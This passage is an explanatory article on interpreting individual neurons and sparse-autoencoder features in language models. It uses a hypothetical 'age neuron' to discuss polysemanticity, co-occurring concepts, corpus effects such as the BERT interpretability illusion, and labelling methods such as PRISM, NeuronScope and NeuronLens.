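# Working out what an ambiguous neuron encodes: patient age, risk factors or old age

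## Why one neuron admits several readings

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes many layers of intermediate numbers to get from the text to the prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these numbers and the computations that produce them. Researchers in this field routinely try to describe what a single number responds to. They usually collect the texts on which the number is highest and look for what those texts have in common, which is often several things.

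A hypothetical "age neuron" is most active at the last word of this note: "Long-standing hypertension and type 2 diabetes, two falls since spring. The patient is 82." Its other top texts also concern elderly patients, and at least four readings fit them. The neuron may respond to the patient's stated age. It may respond to illnesses and risk factors that come with age, in which case a 40-year-old with the same history would also activate it. It may respond to talk of old people, with or without a number. Or it may respond to any two-digit number, including one in a bus timetable. A hospital that wanted to know whether a model relies on a patient's age when it ranks treatments could monitor this neuron if the stated-age reading were right, but if the two-digit reading were right, the neuron would also respond to numbers that have nothing to do with age.

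### Neurons, activations and features

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the representation of each token separately. In the feed-forward part the model multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights and passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of these intermediate coordinates. For neuron j,

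activation = f(h · w_j),

where h is the token's vector, w_j is column j of the first weight matrix and f is the nonlinear function. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the token's vector has entries. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, but an investigator can set the threshold higher, and the choice can change the reading. Some authors use the word "neuron" more widely: Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, apply it to every output coordinate of every affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) in a network.

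An activation belongs to one token of one text. On the note above, the age neuron might take the value 5.8 at "82", 0.4 at "hypertension" and 0 at "spring" (invented figures). GPT-type models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The risk-factor reading is therefore possible only because the note mentions the illnesses before "82". If the note had begun with "82", illnesses mentioned later could not have caused the high activation there.

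Researchers also interpret numbers that are not part of the original network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is an SAE feature. Like a neuron, it has one value per token, so the same questions arise about what it responds to.

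### Four sources of ambiguity

The evidence about a neuron can leave several readings open for quite different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

The age neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, such as patients' ages and football scores. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two real cases from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron was highly active on lipstick and on wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

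Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it encodes more than one concept. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the neuron must activate on texts about each concept, and changing its activation must also alter the model's behaviour on each. No single-concept reading of such a neuron is right, so the correct description joins the concepts with "or".

A neuron can also respond to one concept that happens to occur alongside others. Suppose the age neuron tracks only stated age, but every 82-year-old in the corpus has hypertension. The neuron then has a single correct reading, but it can't be determined from these texts.

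A label can also be too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a "pets" neuron and six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the first three. The label "animal" looks correct to someone who sees only those three images, but it is too broad because it also fits the other three. The label "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat. For the age neuron, "numbers" may be too broad and "82-year-olds with diabetes" too narrow. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features and machine-written labels for them, has a real example of a label that is probably too narrow. The label, for a feature of the small model Pythia-70M, is about mentions of age, "particularly focusing on 'age 9'", and health metrics. But the output tokens that the feature promotes most are "adjustment",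 "stratification" and "gradient", which suggests age as a variable in epidemiology rather than nine-year-olds.

Finally, the wording of a label may be too vague to test. "Age-related content" might or might not cover the Bronze Age, a baby's first birthday or a pension fund. Raters will disagree about such cases, so the neuron's score will depend on who did the rating. Language models write many of these labels from top-activating texts, and Feldhus and Kopf report that the labels vary with the prompt and the model and are often too general. This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because the investigator can rewrite the label until raters agree on it, without collecting new data about the neuron.

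### The argument from identical labels

Co-occurring concepts pose the hardest problem because of how evaluation methods score a concept. For a dataset of n texts, let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the neuron's activations and c = (c₁, …, cₙ) be the concept's labels, where cᵢ is 1 if text i shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Oikarinen and colleagues examined evaluation methods from 19 studies, including human raters judging images and language models predicting activations, and found that almost all of them compute a score s(a, c) from these two lists alone.

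Now take two concepts A and B that have the same label on every text, so that c_A = c_B. Then

s(a, c_A) = s(a, c_B),

because the same function receives the same inputs. The equality holds for every formula s and for every possible neuron. A cleverer score does not help, and neither does a larger corpus in which the two concepts still never come apart. Only a text that shows one concept without the other can help.

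Two concepts whose labels are nearly identical are almost as hard to tell apart as two whose labels are the same. If the labels differ on d of the n texts, only those d texts can be evidence for one concept over the other. If accuracy is the share of texts on which the neuron's firing agrees with the label, the accuracies of the two readings can differ by at most d/n. With 1,000 notes and 10 disagreements (invented figures), the gap cannot exceed one percentage point, and a few labelling mistakes could produce or erase a gap of that size.

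Labelling individual tokens instead of whole texts sometimes separates two readings that would otherwise score the same. In the note about the 82-year-old, "stated age" marks the token "82" and "hypertension" marks a different one. But the activation at "82" may still depend on the illnesses that precede it, so the position of the peak doesn't establish which reading is right. A rater can also label two concepts differently because their descriptions sound different, even when the concepts apply to exactly the same examples. The resulting difference in scores comes from the rater's error.

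Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the term from Quine, uses it for cases where incompatible explanations are equally consistent with all the available evidence, and treats it as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence. This matters in practice because explanations that fit equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen inputs, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. The paper adds that the chance of finding a spurious explanation that fits rises with the number of candidates, and free-text labels offer an enormous number.

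Statistical guarantees do not settle which concept a neuron encodes. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, for a finite set of concepts and independently sampled texts, the concept that scores best on the sample also scores close to the best in the set on the population the texts came from. If age and hypertension always coincide in that population, they score equally well, and the guarantee holds whichever is chosen.

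### How close medical text comes

Two concepts seldom have identical labels across a whole corpus. Hypertension and old age, for example, overlap only partly. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) counts a person as hypertensive if their blood pressure is 130/80 or above or they take medication to lower it. NCHS's *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024) gives a prevalence of 23.4 percent at ages 18–39, 52.5 percent at 40–59 and 71.6 percent at 60 and over.

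Those rates describe people, but a neuron's input is text. A patient's history is more likely to mention hypertension if the patient knows about it. Among adults with the condition, 27.2 percent of those under 40 and 73.7 percent of those aged 60 and over were aware of it. Multiplying prevalence by awareness gives known hypertension in about 6 percent of all adults under 40 and about 53 percent of those aged 60 and over. Known hypertension is therefore about eight times as common in the older group, although hypertension overall is only three times as common. If notes reflect what patients know, hypertension is more strongly associated with age in the notes than in the population.

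That still leaves many older patients without the diagnosis, so a large and varied collection of notes should contain texts that separate the two concepts, but a handful may not. If an investigator reads five notes about randomly chosen people over 60, each with a 71.6 percent chance of hypertension, there is about a 19 percent chance that all five have it. "Old patient" and "hypertensive patient" would then both describe every note. With twenty notes, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. However, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly are not chosen at random, and if most of them come from cardiology reports, twenty may be no better than five. In an experiment on the language model BERT, researchers found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the corpus that supplies the texts.

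Broadening "hypertension" to "risk factors" does not necessarily make the reading correlate more closely with age. Couch, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors in Adults*, counted uncontrolled blood pressure, blood lipids and blood glucose together with obesity. They found at least one of these in 75.3 percent of adults aged 60 and over, but also in 46.3 percent of those aged 20–39. The investigator has to say which risk factors a reading includes before anyone can tell how much it overlaps with age.

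The two-digit reading overlaps with the stated-age reading because every age from 10 to 99 is a two-digit number when written in numerals. A note that gives a patient's age as 82 therefore fits both. Texts that separate the two readings must contain either two-digit numbers that are not ages or ages written out in words.

### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is a well-known candidate explanation for polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that a model's hidden states encode more features than they have dimensions. The directions for these features cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap.

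Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours in two neurons, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The same triangle, turned half round and with other concepts at its corners, looks like this (0.87 stands for √3/2):

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a patient's age | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| a football score | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| a river | −1 | 0 |

To find out whether a text mentions an age, a later layer can multiply the two activations by the entries in the age row and add the products. For a text that mentions only an age, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1. The football and river rows each give −0.5, so setting negative results to zero correctly leaves only age. A text with both an age and a football score produces the activations (1, 0). The same steps then give 0.5 for age, 0.5 for football and 0 for the river, which is also usable.

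The scheme fails when all three concepts appear at full strength, because the activations sum to (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. Weaker mixtures can be ambiguous too. For example, a river at strength 1/3 gives the same activations as a river at strength 1 with the other two concepts at 2/3. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three concepts are present together. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that any one text contains only a few of the many concepts a model can represent.

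Someone who looks only at neuron 1 sees the value 0.5 for ages and 0.5 for football scores, so the neuron is polysemantic. Any network with more concepts than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, because there aren't enough neurons for each concept to have its own. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network has more concepts than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rotating perpendicular directions is enough to make neurons polysemantic. For example, if age is at (0.71, 0.71) and football at (0.71, −0.71), two neurons represent two concepts in perpendicular directions, yet neuron 1 responds equally to both. Barez and colleagues therefore regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

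The ambiguity between age and hypertension comes from the choice of notes, not from superposition. Suppose a model has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and neuron 1 responds only to old age while neuron 2 responds only to hypertension. If we test it on notes in which every old patient has hypertension and no young patient does, both neurons fire on the same notes. Each neuron then fits both readings, although neither is polysemantic.

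Co-occurrence may still affect the network itself. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features for the months of the year that are arranged according to how often they are active together. If a model arranged age and hypertension in a similar way, one neuron could respond to both because they co-occur, and an investigator would have two of the four problems at once.

### Age features on Neuronpedia

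The same difficulties arise with real labels. Neuronpedia lists two labels for an SAE feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One is "ages in medical studies". The other calls the unit a neuron and describes it as activating on numeric tokens (digits and numbers in general).

The feature's activation density on the page, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.003 percent, or three tokens in every 100,000. This is evidence against the broad label, "numeric tokens". Dates, prices and scores make numerals far more common than this in ordinary text, so the feature must be inactive on nearly all of them. The label may correctly describe the tokens on which the feature fires, but it is a poor guide to when the feature will fire. The low density does not establish the medical label either, since doses, sample sizes and follow-up times in medical papers are also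 rare kinds of numeral.

The rest of the page provides little evidence for choosing between the readings. The output tokens that the feature promotes include "PH" and "Elig", and those it suppresses include "demonstrations". None of the listed tokens has a visible connection with age, and no listed effect exceeds 0.07 in size. The page shows "No Known Activations" under activating texts, although a density above zero means that the feature fired somewhere. A second feature from the same SAE has a Neuronpedia label about numeric ages in descriptions of study participants, and a density of 0.009 percent. The wording of the two labels gives no way to predict a text on which only one of these features would fire.

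Competing labels are easy to find elsewhere on Neuronpedia. A feature in layer 24 of Google's Gemma 2 2B has one label that describes a topic, "specific details pertaining to age and medical conditions", and another that gives a phrase, "At the age of". GPT-4o mini wrote the first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the second with a different method. A feature of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, has one label about numeric ages and ageing and another about "age and mortality". It promotes "frail", "dementia" and "Dying", which supports a reading about old people, but the token it promotes most is "adolesc", the beginning of "adolescent".

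Activating texts, where they exist, can resolve much of this ambiguity. Neuronpedia lists dozens for another GPT-2 small feature, whose labels are "numerical age references in sentences" and the vaguer "phrases that reference age as a significant factor". The highest activation, 47.93, falls on the word "of" in "before the age of 65". The model has not yet processed the number at that point, so the feature cannot be responding to "65", either as an age or as a two-digit numeral. It appears to respond to the phrase that introduces an age. Across these texts, the ages that follow include 5, 18 and 87, which also rules out the reading that the feature encodes old people.

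Every excerpt with an activation above 35 concerns a person's age. Excerpts with activations between 20 and 35 mention the age of the dinosaurs, the radiocarbon age of a body and the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and the feature also activates at 6.37 on "the speed of light". An investigator who sets the firing threshold at 35 will therefore report a feature for people's ages, but lowering it to 5 would require an explanation that also covers these other excerpts.

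## Collecting the texts that activate a neuron and sorting them into groups

To collect texts for a neuron, an investigator runs the model over a corpus, records the neuron's activation at every token and keeps some of the texts on which the neuron fired. What these texts have in common depends on the corpus, how many texts the investigator keeps, and whether they keep only those with the highest activations.

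### Choosing a corpus

The four readings of the age neuron are easier to separate with other kinds of writing than with clinical notes, the obvious source of texts that activate it. For each source, the table gives a typical text and the readings under which the neuron should fire at the number in that text.

| Source | Typical text | Readings that predict firing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | "Hypertension, diabetes. Patient is 82" | all four |
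| Obituaries | "died at home, aged 82" | stated age, old people, two-digit numbers |
| Sports pages | "the striker, 19, signed in May" | stated age, two-digit numbers |
| Sports pages | "won by 82 points to 79" | two-digit numbers |
| Product listings | "bookshelf, 82 cm wide" | two-digit numbers |

An investigator who searches only clinical notes may therefore find hundreds of activating texts and still be unable to tell which reading is right. Obituaries usually give the age of an old person, often without a medical history, so firing there would count against the risk-factor reading. Sports pages give the ages of young people, and if the neuron fires on a 19-year-old striker, it is not a neuron for old people. Product listings contain many numbers that aren't ages, and if the neuron stays at zero on all of them, it does not respond to two-digit numbers in general.

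Every corpus has ten texts with the highest activations, even if the neuron hardly responds to anything in it. Suppose the age neuron's activation reaches 5.8 in clinical notes but never exceeds 0.3 in product listings (invented figures). The top ten listings might all be for bookshelves, and someone who saw the texts without the activations could conclude that the neuron encodes furniture dimensions. The investigator should therefore compare both the activations and the themes across corpora.

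Finding enough examples of a rarely active feature also requires a large corpus. One of the Llama features on Neuronpedia was active on three tokens in every 100,000. At that rate, an investigator needs about 1.3 million tokens of text to find 40 activating tokens, and about 33 million to find 1,000. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated labelling, reports that the number of features it could evaluate varied with the corpus, which introduces a small selection bias because features that rarely fire in the chosen corpus drop out of the results.

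### How many texts, and from which part of the range

*FADE* (2025) lists earlier studies that wrote descriptions from the top five texts, from 10 to 20, and from 40. A small sample may miss a topic if the neuron responds to more than one. Suppose ten of the age neuron's top 100 texts are about football scores and the rest are about patients (invented figures). A random draw of ten of these texts has a 33 percent chance of including no football, compared with 0.4 percent for a draw of 40. In an experiment of this kind, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* drew ten texts from a feature's top 100 five separate times and wrote a new explanation for each draw.

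Taking more texts from the top of the ranking does not help if the second concept produces only moderate activations. One study listed in *FADE* suggests sampling at random from a broader set of activating texts, because the resulting descriptions cover more varied examples. Descriptions from the top texts alone are often more concise, but they leave out part of the neuron's behaviour. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the two approaches, testing a feature's description on eight top texts and 16 texts spread across the range of activations.

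Texts on which the neuron does not fire are also useful, provided they resemble the ones on which it does. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a language model receives ten tokens with the highest activations and 15 with an activation of zero, each with five tokens of context on either side. For the age neuron, 15 random tokens with zero activation would probably include few numbers, so they would do little to rule out the two-digit reading. The context is also too short. In the note about the 82-year-old, the five tokens before "82" would cover little more than "The patient is", so a labeller would not see "hypertension" and "diabetes" and could not propose the risk-factor reading. The five tokens after "82" would not help either, because they cannot affect the activation.

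### The BERT illusion

The best-known demonstration that the corpus can determine how a neuron is interpreted comes from a study of BERT, an older Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) represented each sentence by the vector that BERT's final layer computes at a marker before the first word. They use "neuron" for each of the vector's 768 coordinates, rather than for a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. They computed these vectors for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

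On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash, which suggested that the neuron encoded song titles or perhaps that form of question. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. All three searches used the same model, and someone who saw only one of the lists could have labelled the neuron with confidence.

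To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 coordinates. The rest contained random sentences from one corpus. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

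| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences that fitted the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
| highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

These samples are small, but the difference between neurons and random sentences is too large to be due to sampling alone. The 95 percent interval is about 61 to 91 percent for neurons and 5 to 31 percent for random sentences. So a neuron's top sentences do have something in common. However, the patterns often changed with the corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

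The random directions are more troubling for anyone who wants to label neurons, because annotators found patterns for them as often as for neurons. Nobody would expect an arbitrary weighted sum to encode a concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that, in this setting, a convincing description does not distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from, using the sentence's vector. The sentences that lie furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region of the vector space in each corpus, and are about different topics.

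That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second explanation is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest in a given direction will often be similar even if the direction means nothing. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the similarities among a direction's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so closeness may be only part of the reason.

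The third explanation is that people see patterns that are not there. The six annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction. Even for the random sets, they reported a pattern in 19 of 58 individual judgements. An investigator working alone can therefore expect to find a pattern in about one in three random sets.

The patterns that annotators reported for Wikipedia included "age distribution" and census data. Encyclopedia articles about towns often contain such figures. An investigator who had searched only Wikipedia might have claimed to have found an age neuron in BERT.

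The study found some evidence that BERT's individual neurons carry meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, it did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The most consistent words include "can", "is" and "she", which suggests that the stable meanings are less topical than the patterns annotators noticed.

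It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the age neuron. That neuron is a feed-forward unit with a value at every token, while BERT's sentence vector summarises a whole sentence in coordinates that are rarely near zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally. They also describe the top activations in different corpora as similar, but in 62 percent of comparisons between two corpora, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any of the top ten from the other. Some of the conflicting patterns may therefore come from corpora in which a neuron was only weakly active.

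The precautions take little effort in any case. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for a feature of Llama 3.1 8B after linking it to hallucination (unsupported statements by a model) in a specialised dataset. The feature's high activations in 10,000 samples of ordinary chat showed the same pattern. An investigator can also run the whole procedure on random directions to see how often it produces a plausible label by chance.

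Another useful check is whether the same texts activate other neurons. On the Quora questions, one sentence about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of sentences accounted for 48 percent of all top-ten places. If the note about the 82-year-old were among the top texts for dozens of other neurons, it would be weak evidence about the age neuron in particular. Unusual sentences do not explain the whole illusion, however, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 percent.

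### Concepts that a corpus search misses

A search can only return texts that exist in the corpus, and someone who reads only the top result sees even fewer of them. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) compared corpus search with a method that constructs an input for the neuron. They used Imaginet, a model trained on 566,435 image captions. The construction method starts with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary at each of five positions. It adjusts the blends step by step to increase the activation, and gradually forces each one towards a single word.

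One of their neurons is the output unit for the word "race", so its activation is the model's score for "race" as the next word. The five-word sequence in the corpus that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The constructed sequence, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling is in the model's vocabulary), reached 13.32. It showed that motorbike words activate the neuron as well as horse words, while the corpus sequence showed only horse racing.

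The comparison is a little unfair to corpus search, because it uses only the best sequence from the corpus. Captions about motorbike races might have turned up further down the list. The constructed sequence is also not English, so it shows what can activate the neuron but not what usually does. For the age neuron, such an input might mix "82", "widowed" and "hypertension". The investigator could then look for those three words in real texts, but would not yet know whether each of them activates the neuron on its own.

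### Sorting texts into five groups

If a neuron may respond to several concepts, a single description of all its texts will tend to be vague or incomplete. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method, PRISM, that sorts the texts into groups and describes each group separately. The name stands for Polysemantic FeatuRe Identification and Scoring Method. It works as follows:

1. The model processes excerpts of 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. PRISM ranks the excerpts by the neuron's mean activation and takes 1,000 of them at evenly spaced ranks within the top 1 percent.
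2. A second model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the 1,000 vectors into five groups so that the vectors in a group lie close together.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, receives the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label.
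5. PRISM converts the five labels into vectors and averages the similarity of all ten pairs. This is the polysemanticity score. Despite the name, a low score means that the labels differ and the neuron is probably polysemantic.

For example, OpenAI had listed a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, its 2019 model, as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

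Several of these steps could mislead us about the age neuron. Ranking by mean activation, for example, can put texts with many weak activations above texts with a single strong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the neuron takes the value 5.8 at "82" and zero at the other 511 tokens of an excerpt, so its mean is 0.011. In a second excerpt of the same length, it takes the value 0.4 at each of 20 illnesses and zero elsewhere, so its mean is 0.016. The second excerpt ranks higher, although the neuron responds most strongly to the age.

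The grouping step uses the meaning of the whole excerpt, not just the tokens on which the neuron fired. A neuron that responded only to stated ages might therefore yield one group of obituaries, one of clinical notes and one of sports reports. K-means always returns five groups when set to produce five, so the number of groups is no evidence of polysemanticity. PRISM relies on the labels to show when groups share a concept. This can work. For one neuron, both Gemini and a human who had not seen Gemini's labels described almost every group as being about units or measurements of time. But if the labels for the age neuron were "details of funerals", "hospital admissions" and "football transfers", the score would wrongly suggest several concepts.

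To test the labels, the PRISM researchers had Gemini write ten new texts for each one and compared the neuron's mean activation on these with its mean activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen text written for the label has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unrelated text. A useless label scores 0.5. Whether AUC is a sound measure is a separate matter, but the comparison between methods is informative even if we accept it. These are the results for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

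| Source of the five labels | Best of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM with random sentences in place of activating ones | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| labels that PRISM wrote for other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

An earlier method, GPT-Explain, writes one description per neuron and scored 0.64. PRISM's best label scored much higher, but it was the best of five. The bottom row shows how much picking the best of five can raise a score. Labels that belong to other neurons score close to chance on average, but the best of five such labels reaches 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's description of the right neuron. A fair comparison would let GPT-Explain write five descriptions and keep the best.

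The best-of-five result still shows that PRISM usually finds at least one good label, because 0.85 is well above the 0.65 expected from luck alone. It does not show that the other four labels are correct. They average 0.60, given the best score of 0.85 and the mean of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the other four in the bottom row. The result also does not show that these neurons encode several concepts, since a neuron with a single concept could also produce one good label and four poor ones.

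The advantage also depends on the model. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of five labels scored 0.71 and the mean was 0.52, barely above chance. The labels for a Llama neuron were often as dissimilar as labels drawn at random from different neurons. PRISM interprets this as a sign that Llama's features are more diverse. Given the low mean score, the labels may also be dissimilar because many of them are wrong. For SAE features in two other models, even the best of PRISM's five labels scored no higher than a single description from a competing method.

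The researchers also repeated the test with excerpts from elsewhere in the activation range. Labels based on excerpts from the top quarter did as well as those from the top 1 percent, with a best-of-five score of 0.85. Labels from the three lower quarters scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.68 for random sentences.

### Counting concepts from explanations

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o reads chat and web texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes several broad explanations. It then splits these into single conditions, each in the form "This neuron activates when ...". The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups conditions with similar meanings. Unlike k-means, it determines the number of groups from the data. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites one explanation per group up to five times, keeping the version that best predicts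 the neuron's activations.

Each group counts as one concept. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often. The average ranged from 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Neurons that fire this often probably respond to more concepts than a typical neuron, so these averages may be too high for the layer as a whole. A neuron that fired only on patients' ages would probably not have been among the 200.

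The count also depends on what GPT-4o writes. For one Llama neuron, it turned three explanations into 16 conditions, which the algorithm reduced to six groups, each with its own explanation. One of the six explanations is about the "#" that begins a comment in Python code, and another is about the first character of a line that begins a comment. In Python these are often the same character, so the count of six probably includes one concept twice. Another of the six mentions empty or oddly placed double braces. The method appears to use double braces to mark the activating tokens in the texts that GPT-4o reads, so this explanation may be a by-product of the marking.

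The final rewriting step raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.1 in every layer. This is evidence that the wording improved, but not that the number of concepts is right, because the groups are already fixed when rewriting begins. The main comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show whether another way of grouping would have predicted the activations better.

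### Assigning concepts to ranges of activation

The strength of the activation might separate concepts that share a neuron. For example, the age neuron could take values around 5 for patients' ages and around 2 for football scores. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on this idea, called NeuronLens. The neurons in that paper are coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer, not feed-forward units.

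NeuronLens needs texts that already have labels, such as news articles marked as world, sports, business or science and technology. For each neuron and each concept, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations on texts with that label. The concept's range is then

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

which contains about 98.8 percent of the values if they follow a normal distribution. Haider and colleagues found that they nearly always did, to within a tolerance of 10 percent. In one Llama neuron, activations near the mean for science and technology came from articles about microchips, those near the top of the range from articles with a business angle, and those near the bottom from articles that touched on sport or world news.

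Ranges this wide overlap easily. If two concepts have the same standard deviation, their ranges are separate only when their means are more than five standard deviations apart. As an invented example, suppose activations for ages have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those for football scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The range for ages is 3.75 to 6.25 and the range for football scores is 0 to 4, so an activation of 3.9 could indicate either concept.

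Haider and colleagues' measurements only partly support their description of the overlap between concepts as limited. In a BERT model trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, 86 percent of comparisons between two concepts showed an overlap below a quarter, which is not surprising because such training pushes the categories apart. In a Llama model without such training, 76 percent of comparisons between emotions showed an overlap of more than half. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate the concepts in a polysemantic neuron.

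Their intervention experiments support the same conclusion. When they set the selected neurons in Llama to zero to remove one news category, accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 percentage points. When they zeroed only the activations within that category's range, it fell by 48 points. Accuracy on the target category fell equally in both cases. Using ranges therefore made the intervention more precise, but most of the damage to the other categories remained.

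Ranges cannot distinguish between concepts that always occur together, because both labels apply to the same texts and so produce the same range.

### Two groups of texts, one possible cause

Suppose the corpus is varied enough that a clustering algorithm divides the age neuron's texts into two clear groups, one of texts that state an advanced age and one of texts that discuss hypertension without giving an age. The neuron may still encode one concept rather than two. The model may combine many clues into an estimate of whether the patient is old, and the neuron may respond to that estimate. Both a stated age of 82 and hypertension would raise the estimate.

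Both accounts can predict the same activations on these texts. If they do, the clustering algorithm will return the same two groups whichever account is true. Better text vectors or a different number of groups would not change this.

The "race" neuron is a real example of two groups with one role. Horse words and motorbike words would fall into separate clusters, but both activate the neuron because both make "race" a likely next word. We know this only because the neuron is an output unit, whose role is fixed by the model's design. For a neuron in the middle of a network, the investigator needs information that isn't in the texts. *DUNE* (2026), for example, groups a neuron's activations by the units in the previous layer that caused them, although two sets of units could still be evidence for a single concept.

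The two accounts predict different activations for a 30-year-old with hypertension. If the neuron encodes hypertension itself, it should fire on this patient too. If it encodes the model's estimate that a patient is old, the stated age should override the diagnosis and keep the activation low.

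## Separating concepts that occur together

A note about a 30-year-old with hypertension is informative because two interpretations of the age neuron predict different activations for it. In a contrast test, the investigator works out what each interpretation predicts for particular texts, finds or writes texts where the predictions differ, and measures the neuron's activation on them.

A prediction has to specify a text, a token and a range of activations. An example is "the activation exceeds 2 at the number in 'The patient is 82' and stays below 1 at the number in 'The dose is 82 mg'", whereas "the neuron responds to age" is too vague. The investigator should also make the prediction before measuring, on texts that did not suggest the reading. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which uses "neuron" for an SAE feature, reports a descriptive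 rule for 79 percent of randomly chosen features, but only 26 percent passed a test on held-out data.

### Choosing texts that separate the readings

Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, calculate which experiment would best separate two hypotheses about neurons that are active when an animal judges the tilt of a striped pattern. One is that their activity represents only how well the image fits each possible tilt (the likelihood). The other is that it also depends on which tilts are common in the current setting (the posterior).

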